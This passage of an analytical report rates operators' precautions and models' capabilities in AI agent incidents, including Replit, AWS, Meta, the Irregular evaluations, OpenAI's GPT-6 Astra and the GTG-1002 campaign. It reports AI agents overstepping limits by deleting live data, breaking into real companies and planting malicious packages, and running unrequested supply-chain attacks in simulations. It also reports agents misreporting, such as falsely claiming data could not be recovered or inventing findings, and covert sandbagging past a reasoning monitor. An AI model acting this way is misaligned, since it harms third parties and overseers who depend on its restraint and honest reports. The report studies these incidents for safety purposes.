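The burden of a precaution includes any benefits lost by taking it. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may not show what a model could do for them. This is a serious argument for deliberately connecting some tests, with limits and monitoring. It doesn't justify leaving the connection on by mistake, since an operator who did so never weighed the benefit against the risk.

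### Common practice can be careless

A company can be careless even when it follows common practice, though companies accused of carelessness often cite that practice in their defence. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), also decided by Hand. Two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the American east coast in 1928. Neither had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed weather forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. The owners argued that few tugs carried radios. Hand agreed that common practice is usually a fair measure of care, but held that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices."

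Operators of AI agents seem to be such a trade. In the Help Net Security survey, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Most also agreed that limiting what AI can reach matters more than predicting every threat. But when asked for their two main controls, about a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, fewer than chose any other option. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* covers a smaller survey by Salt Labs, in which only 17.5% could automatically stop an agent that behaved unexpectedly in production. Salt's parent company sells security software and benefits from alarming numbers, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Even so, an operator with no automatic stop can't defend itself by saying that most others lack one too.

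Written guidance is better evidence of what competent operators knew, if it predates the incident. On 3 June 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published the brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. The brief recommends sandboxes, limits on outgoing network traffic, the least access that will do the job, and human confirmation before an irreversible step. It emphasizes controls outside the agent's reasoning, which the agent's instructions cannot override. It also warns that people who click through approval requests may create only an illusion of oversight.

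The brief mostly concerns agents in ordinary use rather than hacking tests, and it came out after several of the incidents described below. Judging the January or May incidents by it would be unfair. But it cites general security standards, such as NIST's, that were already in force, and restricting a machine's network access was not a new idea in 2026. The British government's guidance of August 2026 and the American practices of October came too late to be used in judging the July incidents, but they will count against anyone who ignores them later.

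### What the operator could have expected

A charge of negligence is weaker if nobody could have expected the new ability, and stronger if the operator's own tests had already shown it. The standard also includes what the operator should have known, because an operator that never tests its agents shouldn't benefit from its ignorance.

How narrowly one describes the event also matters, because almost any incident is unforeseeable in its exact details. Courts generally ask whether someone could have foreseen that kind of harm, and the same approach works for the practice rating.

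A well-known early warning about AI agents comes from OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, a report on safety tests published in September 2024. ZME Science quotes the relevant passages. The model's task was to break into a server and retrieve hidden text called the flag, but a bug kept the server from starting. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured service that managed the test machines, and used it to start a new copy of the target that revealed the flag.

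OpenAI called this behaviour benign troubleshooting of the kind it expected from its models. It also said that its security did not rely on the barrier the model had got around, and that its infrastructure had stayed secure. If so, this was good practice, because a second barrier was in place when the first one failed. But OpenAI added that the episode reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power-seeking". Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and access.

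From then on, anyone running such tests could expect that a model might leave the intended route when its task was broken and use any misconfiguration it could find. The o1 case is therefore strong evidence that the more ordinary escapes were foreseeable. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI should have foreseen the July 2026 escape, because it did not show that a model would discover a previously unknown vulnerability.

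Some security specialists say there were earlier warnings. In Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests*, Snehal Antani of Horizon3.ai says that his company's prototype escaped from a colleague's home network in 2019 by logging into a device with a default password and then passing through a misconfigured firewall. Evan Peña of the start-up Armadin describes an agent that tried to break out of the machine hosting its exercise because it had reasoned that the flag it was looking for might be on the system behind it. Both accounts are recollections that the founders shared with a reporter in August 2026. They make the behaviour look predictable, but an AI developer could only have learned from them if it had heard them at the time. OpenAI's system card is much better evidence of what OpenAI knew.

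A developer also has limited grounds for claiming surprise at the result of a hacking test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that safety tests happen before a model's release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of." A developer who runs a test to find out how dangerous a model is should plan containment on the assumption that the model may be dangerous.

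### Four cases

#### Replit, July 2025

When Replit's coding agent deleted the investor Jason Lemkin's records, the basic fault was that an agent building a prototype could change a live database. Software teams have long kept test and live data apart to prevent this, and Lemkin's warnings in capital letters were no substitute for that separation. The agent then told him, falsely, that the data could not be recovered. He could easily have given up on restoring it because he was relying on the agent's account.

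Huang takes the story from Fortune. His point that people approve steps rather than outcomes may hold for agents in general, but separate databases would have stopped this deletion even with that problem unsolved. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote publicly that the deletion was unacceptable and that the company was introducing automatic separation of development and live databases.

#### Amazon Web Services, 2025

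Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a 13-hour outage after an in-house AI coding tool deleted a working environment to recreate it. Huang notes that Amazon had set a target for engineers' use of the tool only weeks earlier. The missing precaution was a limit on the tool's permissions, or a second person's approval for important deletions.

Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, in the form of misconfigured access controls, and not AI. This reply defends the tool but admits a fault in the setup, because people are supposed to get access controls right before they give a tool the power to delete. Amazon also said the outage affected a single service in one region, which reduces the size of the loss but doesn't change what went wrong. According to Futurism, Amazon's leaders acknowledged in March 2026 that AI-assisted changes were disrupting its shopping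 business and promised more oversight of how staff make them.

#### Meta's internal incident, March 2026

Futurism, drawing on reports by The Information and The Verge, describes an engineer at Meta who asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and another employee acted on it. For almost two hours, engineers could see sensitive company and user data they had no permission to view. Meta gave the event its second-highest severity level.

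A Meta spokesperson replied that "no user data was mishandled" and that the agent had only answered a question. The spokesperson also said that the employee dealing with the agent knew it was a bot, and that the engineer who followed its advice would have prevented the problem by checking more. But posting to the forum was itself an action, and nobody had approved it. The spokesperson is right about the engineer, but if one person acting on bad advice could expose that much data, Meta also needed a second check on changes to access. Outsiders don't know whether such a check existed and failed, or what ended the exposure.

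#### The Irregular evaluations, 2026

Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI all hired Irregular to test their models' hacking skills, and models from all four reached real systems on the internet. Anthropic's account is the most detailed. Anthropic's models had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The prompt set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

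In one test, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a second test, the model published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In a third, the model failed to reach its target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. The first and third cases followed the pattern of the o1 test, in which the intended target didn't work and the model looked elsewhere.

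Irregular says its engineers normally check whether a fictional name belongs to anyone, but this domain was too obscure for them to notice. That slip is understandable, but the internet connection is harder to excuse. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor, in *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), that shutting off internet access is one of the "basic control measures". In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He also said the fix was "actually very straightforward" and took less than a day, so by his account the burden of taking the precaution, B in Hand's formula, was tiny.

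Time pressure is a poor excuse, because the companies chose the timetable. Irregular's evaluations typically have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours.

No alert went off, and Anthropic says neither company knew about the open connection until it reviewed its old transcripts in July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. The earliest case that review found was from April. A fourth case, from January, came to light only in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Irregular says monitoring is difficult because the logs of a hacking test are full of hacking, and the break-ins tended to come after hundreds of steps. This is a fair point about reading transcripts, but it is less convincing for network traffic, since a test that should have no internet connection shouldn't produce any internet traffic.

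The developers replied in different ways:

- Anthropic listed precautions that either company could have taken, including checking every route to the internet before the tests and monitoring the logs as they ran. It said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own alone. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values.
- Meta said that its model had neither escaped a secure test environment nor carried out an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).
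- Google told the Wall Street Journal that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, once by cracking a password and twice with login details it found in public. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google saw no need to tell the public, because the model had stopped by itself and done no harm. Google did inform the three companies.

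Meta's reply addresses capability but not practice. If anything, an attack that needed no advanced skill reflects worse on the people who ran the test, because they had every reason to expect it. ETV Bharat reports Google's view that its safety checks had worked as intended, but the model stopped only after it had got into other people's systems. The checks may have limited the damage, but they did not contain the test.

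Anthropic deserves some credit for responding quickly. It began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and contacted the victims it could reach within the week. None of those victims had noticed anything. This improves the rating for what happened after 23 July, but not for the preceding months, when nobody checked.

A company that hires a contractor is still responsible for the work. Anthropic had supplied models without their usual safeguards, so it had good reason to confirm that the contractor's sandbox was closed. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now requires outside testers to meet certain conditions before they run such models.

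The table gives each case's answers to the five questions, with a provisional practice rating.

| | Replit | AWS | Meta, internal | Irregular evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable? | Yes, as a kind of error | Yes, as a kind of error | Yes, chatbots often give wrong answers | Yes, at least since the o1 test |
| Ordinary or cheap precaution | Separate test and live data | Narrow permissions or a second approval | Approval before posting and a check on access changes | No route to the internet |
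| Missing or defeated? | Missing | Misconfigured, by Amazon's account | Approval missing or ignored; access check unknown | Missing, though both companies thought it was there |
| Alerts | None known | Unknown | Unknown; over in two hours | None until the July review |
| Would it have prevented the harm? | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Practice rating | Poor, high confidence | Poor, medium confidence | Moderate shortfall, low confidence | Poor, high confidence |

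Three of the operators blamed human error or a faulty setup. Each benefited from this explanation because it protects the AI product's reputation, so their claims that the model was not at fault need separate evidence.

### Basic precautions or perfect containment

Many security practitioners who spoke to reporters thought that AI developers had skipped the basics. Aviv Nahum of Above Security called the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents "preventable security mistakes" in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (August 2026). Others at the Black Hat security conference told Axios they were surprised that the developers couldn't see what their agents were doing in real time. CSO Online interviewed half a dozen security professionals for an article in October. *The Agents Didn't Go Rogue* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post about that article, reports that they did not see the breakouts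 since July as a sign of misaligned AI.

Several of these people run companies that sell protection against such mistakes, and most of them were judging from public statements. This hardly matters for the Irregular evaluations, because Irregular, the company at the centre of the affair, agrees with them. It writes that "better implementation of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind".

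The usual reply is that even competent operators don't achieve perfect containment, so one flaw doesn't prove carelessness. A threat-hunting manager at the security firm Forescout argues in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that even controlled environments can contain unintended paths, and that a persistent agent may find them. Matt Fredrikson, whose company Gray Swan tests models before release, told Semafor that you can follow every best practice and still feel that "you probably need new best practices". Both work for companies that sell security services too, but they are right that perfection is not the standard, since well-run companies regularly discover flaws in their software.

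How far this reply helps depends on the security gap. An executive at the email security firm Mimecast writes in TechRadar's *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that OpenAI's agents did something new in July, while Anthropic's and Meta's used access that a person had left open. An operator can reasonably say it didn't know about a flaw that the software's own maker hadn't found, but not that it didn't know about an internet connection that a simple test would have revealed.

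Even for an unknown flaw, the reply excuses only the failure of the first barrier. If every sandbox may have a hole, a competent operator also needs a second barrier, someone watching the run, and a quick way to stop it. James Shires and Max Smeets, two academic researchers quoted by Adaptive Security, said that "a sandbox is not meaningfully isolated just because its designers intended it to be". The more a developer expects containment to fail sometimes, the more reason it has to add these other safeguards. The practice rating for the July intrusion will therefore depend less on the unknown flaw than on those safeguards, including what OpenAI did about the alerts it received in June and July.

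The standard for good practice also rises as models become more capable. Irregular expects that better use of existing safeguards may then stop being enough. In Hand's formula, the probability of harm would go up while the burden of a precaution stayed the same, so precautions that were optional for one model would be required for the next. An operator can therefore fall into poor practice by running a more capable model in the same setup.

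## Judging the capability

The capability rating starts from the list of the agent's actions in the case file, because the harm an agent did is a poor guide to its ability. An agent that guesses a password and one that finds a previously unknown flaw can both get into the same company's database, and the news coverage can be much the same.

### Rating the steps

The first job is to split what the agent did into steps small enough that each needs mainly one kind of skill. Four questions apply to each step:

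- Difficulty: how much skill and time would a person need?
- Novelty: had an AI system done this before?
- Human help: what did people contribute, before the run and during it?
- Reliability: how often does the agent succeed when it tries again?

An outsider can judge difficulty using the scale in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which sorts short hacking tasks by the experience a person would need. The lowest level requires a technical background but little knowledge of security. An "apprentice" task requires roughly one to three years of security experience, a "practitioner" task three to ten, and an "expert" task more than ten. Most readers will need a specialist's published opinion to place a step in an incident on this scale.

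The time a task takes a person is a rougher measure. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had experts' actual times for just over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. AISI also warns that AI systems struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. A step that would take a person a week of tedious reading may therefore be easy for an AI system.

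Novelty here means new for an AI system, even if human hackers have used the method for decades.

Human help is the easiest of the four to overlook. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model the company released in September 2026, describes how people normally hunt for software flaws with an agent. The person suggests ideas, points the agent at a promising part of the program and keeps it away from dead ends. The phrase "the AI found the flaw" could describe this arrangement or one in which the person gave a single short instruction and no further help.

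Reliability matters more as an attack gets longer. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and any failure ends the run. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the attack in about 19% of runs (0.95³²). To complete it in 30% of runs, the agent would have to get each step right about 96% of the time. The arithmetic is crude because real agents can retry failed steps, but it shows why completing a long attack unattended can be a new capability even if every step uses a known technique.

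The table applies these questions to the cases whose practice the previous section rated.

| | Hardest known step | Human help | Repetition | Capability rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Deleting records it had access to | The setup supplied the access | Unknown | Low, high confidence |
| AWS | Deleting an environment it had access to | The setup supplied the access | Unknown | Low, high confidence |
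| Meta, internal | Posting an answer, which was wrong | An employee acted on it | Unknown | Low, high confidence |
| Google's Gemini, tested by Irregular | Cracking a password | None reported during the runs | Three companies; total runs unknown | Low, medium confidence |
| Anthropic's models, tested by Irregular | Breaking into real companies; planting a malicious package | None reported during the runs | Four runs attacked the same company | Low to moderate, low confidence |

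The last rating is the least certain because it is hard to establish how unusual such actions were for an AI system in early 2026.

### What earlier systems had done

The next question is whether the same ability was already on public record by the day of the incident. The main sources are developers' system cards and tests by government institutes, supplemented by incident databases. A precedent should match the incident in the kind of action, its difficulty and the amount of help the model had. For example, a model that exploited a flaw after someone told it where to look is not a precedent for one that found the flaw alone.

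The cut-off matters because the record changes fast. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, the type of hacking test used on o1. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had scored 76% by November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Anyone who judged a December incident by the August score would have thought it far more novel than it was.

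The best public baseline for attacks on whole networks is The Last Ones, a simulated company network that AISI built. It has about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) says this involves scouting the network, exploiting weaknesses, stealing login details, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar programs function. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, so even a failed run shows how far the agent got. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

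In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the simulation. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported 6 completions in 10 attempts for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the first version had never done.

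Ten attempts is a small sample. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). If the two checkpoints were equally able, a gap as large as 3 against 6 would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is therefore an important part of the case that the newer checkpoint was stronger.

The episode also shows why the case file needs the exact version of a model, since a precedent under the same product name may concern a weaker one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that some tests had found Mythos Preview about level with GPT-5.5 because they used the earlier version of Mythos Preview. On many of the tests, the models also scored so close to the maximum that the results could hardly show a difference between them.

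AISI concluded from its first result that Mythos Preview was "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had gained access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. After April 2026, an agent that took over a small, neglected network was therefore doing something already on public record, but doing the same while a security team fought back would have gone beyond that record.

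By May, models from more than one developer had the ability. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer can't assume that a model lacks the ability just because nobody trained it to hack.

AISI also measures progress by how long a hacking task a model can complete 80% of the time, with length measured by the time an expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks at that rate. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for the best models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, so its estimates for the strongest models are very uncertain.

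AISI found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2, the best model that anyone could download, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A capability rating therefore needs a date. An action that deserved a high rating in February could deserve a low one by autumn, even though it is no less dangerous.

The public record is also incomplete, since developers test models for months before they publish anything. An outsider can therefore say at most that a capability goes beyond anything publicly known, not that it is the first of its kind.

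### What one incident proves

One confirmed success proves that the system can do the task at least sometimes, with the tools, time, permissions and help it had. Its true ability may be much greater, even in that setup.

Estimating an agent's success rate from a reported success requires knowing how many attempts it made. An agent that succeeds only 1% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 independent runs. If the public hears only about a successful run, the agent looks formidable even though it nearly always fails. The success rate hardly matters to the victim, but it matters for predicting how often the same thing will happen elsewhere.

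A claim about what a model can do should include the setup, because the same model can do more with more resources. When AISI measures task length, it allows each model 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per task. Without that cap, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the figure. In the network simulation, it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that results would still improve with more. A break-in that took a weekend of computing therefore doesn't show that the agent could do it in ten minutes, and an agent that fails on a small budget might succeed on a larger one.

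OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, likewise calls any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities in tests "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because better tools and methods keep appearing.

An absence of incidents doesn't show that a model lacks a capability. The model may never have tried or had the opportunity, or a safeguard may have stopped it. Incidents may also go unnoticed, as the break-ins during Irregular's tests did for months. Statistics can help only when the conditions are known. If an agent had a real opportunity in each of 300 similar runs, tried every time and never succeeded, its success rate in that setup is probably below 1%. Reports of ordinary use almost never establish those conditions.

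Failures are ambiguous as well. When an agent stalls partway through a simulated attack, AISI can't tell from the agent's progress alone whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. A hint from an attacker might make up for the missing hacking skill.

A model might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's testers told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read only its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. The same monitor caught nearly all of the deliberate errors made by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Because Astra was following instructions, the experiment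 is evidence that it can sandbag, but not that it tends to. It is still a reason not to treat a low test score as proof that a model is harmless.

### What the thresholds ask for

News reports often ask whether an incident "crossed" a developer's threshold. Most of the wording is hard to satisfy with a single event.

OpenAI has two capability levels for hacking. A model reaches the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It can do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with decent defences), or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

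A model is Critical if it can work "without human intervention" to produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems". An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to break in. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal.

| Words in OpenAI's thresholds | Can one incident satisfy them? |
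|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Yes, for the flaw in question, if its maker confirms that it hadn't known |
| "without human intervention" | Yes, if investigators can read the instructions and the full log |
| "hardened" | Only if someone documents the target's defences |
| "novel strategies" | Only after a comparison with earlier attacks |
| "many" systems, "all severity levels" | No; this takes tests on a range of targets, or many incidents |
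| "removes existing bottlenecks" | No; this takes a comparison of what attackers can do with and without the model |

The second Critical condition doesn't include the word "many", so a single well-documented attack on several hardened targets could in principle satisfy it. No single incident could satisfy the first condition.

The other two developers' thresholds are easy to misapply. CB-1 and CB-2, in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, cover help with known and novel chemical and biological weapons, respectively, so a hacking incident can't cross either. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does have a critical capability level for hacking. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches that level if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. Testing a threshold for help, which developers call "uplift", requires comparing people who have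 the model with people who don't. An incident in which an agent acts alone may show a lot about its skill without providing that comparison.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is also partly a matter of judgement. OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have crossed one, but the decision "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. When OpenAI announces that a model has crossed a threshold, it is therefore reporting a decision as well as test results.

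The wording of a threshold can also change, so anyone who cites one should record its date. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to revise the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way.

### How Astra came to be Critical

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at the Critical level. The company made different claims at different stages of reaching that decision.

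On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability, based on a few days of internal tests and on experts' assessments. "Cannot rule out" means that the evidence no longer excludes the ability, which is a good reason to add safeguards but doesn't show that the ability exists. On 18 August, OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

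OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated on 1 September that the model met the threshold. The published evidence came from several kinds of test.

Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench is the most eye-catching result but the weakest evidence of its capability. The benchmark tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, into working exploits. These flaws were already public, so they may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI acknowledges that the score may be inflated.

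OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and, during the test, found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The expert-led tests are closest to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools. They watched for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra built a chain of exploits that broke through a widely used browser and took control of the computer running it. This took 29 hours. The experts then found that the tested version lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra adapted the attack to that release in another 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

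Irregular, the contractor whose tests had let models onto the internet, also examined Astra for OpenAI. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, including unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

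These results fit most of the first Critical condition, because the exploits worked, the flaws were unknown and nobody guided the model. It is harder to establish "many hardened" systems and "all severity levels" from two main targets, a browser and an operating system, especially given Irregular's result. OpenAI withheld the product names to protect systems that may still be vulnerable, so outsiders can't judge the defences.

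The designation is a sound precaution, because tests show only the minimum a model can do, and waiting until a model has broken into "many" critical systems would defeat the purpose of a threshold. It deserves medium confidence as a literal description of what Astra has demonstrated. Astra took no part in the July intrusion, so the designation can't support a high capability rating for that incident.

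### GTG-1002, a disputed claim

The Astra tests at least had known conditions. A developer's account of a real attack may give outsiders much less information, as did Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. This was not a control incident, because attackers directed the agent, but it raises the same questions about capability.

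Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The hackers had broken the work into innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was helping with legitimate security testing.

Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, complained that the report left out indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other defenders recognise an attack and check claims about it. Beaumont also pointed out that existing defences would probably detect the publicly available tools the group used. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica he doubted that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else.

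Readers also can't tell what total the percentage is based on. If it counts actions, an agent that sends thousands of trivial requests will easily reach 90%. The people chose the targets and built the system that directed the agent, and their tenth of the actions could have required most of the skill.

Within days, Anthropic corrected its claim that the AI made thousands of requests per second, changing it to thousands of requests, often several per second. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that people were involved only at a few critical points, where they told Claude to continue or questioned a result. Neither the correction nor Klein's account supplied the missing traces. The original report did admit, against the company's interest, that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have login details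 that didn't work. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The individual steps look unremarkable, since the group relied mostly on existing tools. If anything was new, it was how much of a real campaign an agent ran with little direction. Later tests make that easier to believe. However, no model finished AISI's simulated network, which had no defenders, until April 2026, about seven months after Anthropic detected the campaign. People could have used the decision points to supply skills the agent lacked.

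GTG-1002 therefore gets a moderate capability rating, with low confidence. Confirmation from the victims would help, but the rating depends more on log data on how many attempts failed, what the human operators typed, and how much work the agent had to repeat because its first answer was false.

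## Separating the model's part from the setup's part

Both ratings are still provisional, because every incident involves both a model and the setup people built around it. The best way to separate their effects is to change one and keep the other fixed. Running an older model in the same setup shows what the newer model added, and running the newer model in a better setup shows how much the original setup contributed.

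### Three chances in a row

Most of the incidents so far needed an opening, such as a live internet connection, an excessive permission or a software flaw. The agent then had to find the opening and use it. That gives a simple chain:

chance of an incident per run = chance that an opening exists × chance that the model finds it × chance that the model uses it

The chance of finding an opening applies only to runs that have one, and the chance of using it applies only to runs in which the model has found it.

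The chance that an opening exists depends mostly on practice, though leaving a flaw that nobody could have known about isn't poor practice. Whether the model finds the opening depends on its capability, and whether it uses the opening depends on its propensity. The setup also affects the model's behaviour during the run. A bigger computing budget gives the model longer to search, and a task with no honest solution gives it more reason to use whatever it finds. A comparison of two models therefore has to keep the setup fixed.

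Suppose, purely for illustration, that a laboratory's tests have an opening in 10% of runs. An older model finds the opening 5% of the time and uses it in 20% of those cases, so the chance of an incident in a given run is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001. A newer model finds it 50% of the time and uses it in 40% of those cases, so the chance is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.02. If the laboratory cuts openings to 1% of runs, the newer model's chance of an incident falls to 0.002.

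| Incidents per 10,000 runs (illustrative) | Openings in 1% of runs | Openings in 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 | 10 |
| Newer model | 20 | 200 |

The newer model multiplies the risk by 20 in either column, because it finds openings ten times as often and uses them twice as often. Most of the added risk therefore comes from its greater capability. Training it to be as restrained as the older model would only halve the risk.

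### Why the blame has no fixed split

Suppose the laboratory starts with the older model and openings in 1% of runs. It then adopts the newer model and, in the same month, lets openings rise to 10%. The chance of an incident goes from 0.0001 to 0.02, a rise of 0.0199. The share of that rise we attribute to the model depends on which change we count first.

| | Due to the model | Due to the setup |
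|---|---|---|
| Count the model first | 0.0019 | 0.0180 |
| Count the setup first | 0.0190 | 0.0009 |
| Average of both orders | about 0.0105 | about 0.0095 |

The model's share of the rise is about 10% or 95%, depending on which change is counted first. A company could pick whichever figure suited it without making an arithmetic error. A standard solution is to average the two figures, which gives what is known as the Shapley value. The average favours neither order, but using it is still a convention.

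Asking how much risk each fix would remove is usually more helpful. In the example, going back to the better setup would prevent 90% of the incidents, and going back to the older model would prevent 95%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because most of the incidents needed both the newer model and the worse setup. So "an older model wouldn't have done this" and "a better sandbox would have stopped it" can both be true of the same incident.

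### Different models in the same setup

When a test tells agents to break in, differences in their results mainly reflect capability rather than willingness. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes such a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Three OpenAI models were tested with their safeguards off. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

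The chance of finding a way through this network therefore rose from near zero with Sol to near one with Astra. An operator whose sandbox had contained Sol couldn't assume it would contain Astra. But Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre pointed out that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

Propensity is harder to compare. Before Astra's release, AISI tested whether the model would attack outsiders when told only to complete a hacking evaluation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that language models simulated the whole environment, so nothing the agents did reached a real system. AISI also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

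Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). If Astra and Sol had the same number of runs, the percentages imply at least 48 each. With 48 runs each, Astra would have completed 14 attacks and Sol 3, and a gap that wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the two models behaved alike.

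The model clearly made a difference in this test, but several things limit what the figures prove:

- A completed attack takes both ability and willingness. A weaker model might have tried just as often and failed more, so the gap isn't purely one of propensity.
- AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently from how it would on a real network.
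- Astra often asked for permission, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. The other two models never asked. The reply was part of the setup, and it may have raised only Astra's rate.
- The size of the gap depends on the comparison model. Astra's rate is between four and five times Sol's, but no multiple describes its distance from GPT-5.5, which never completed an attack.

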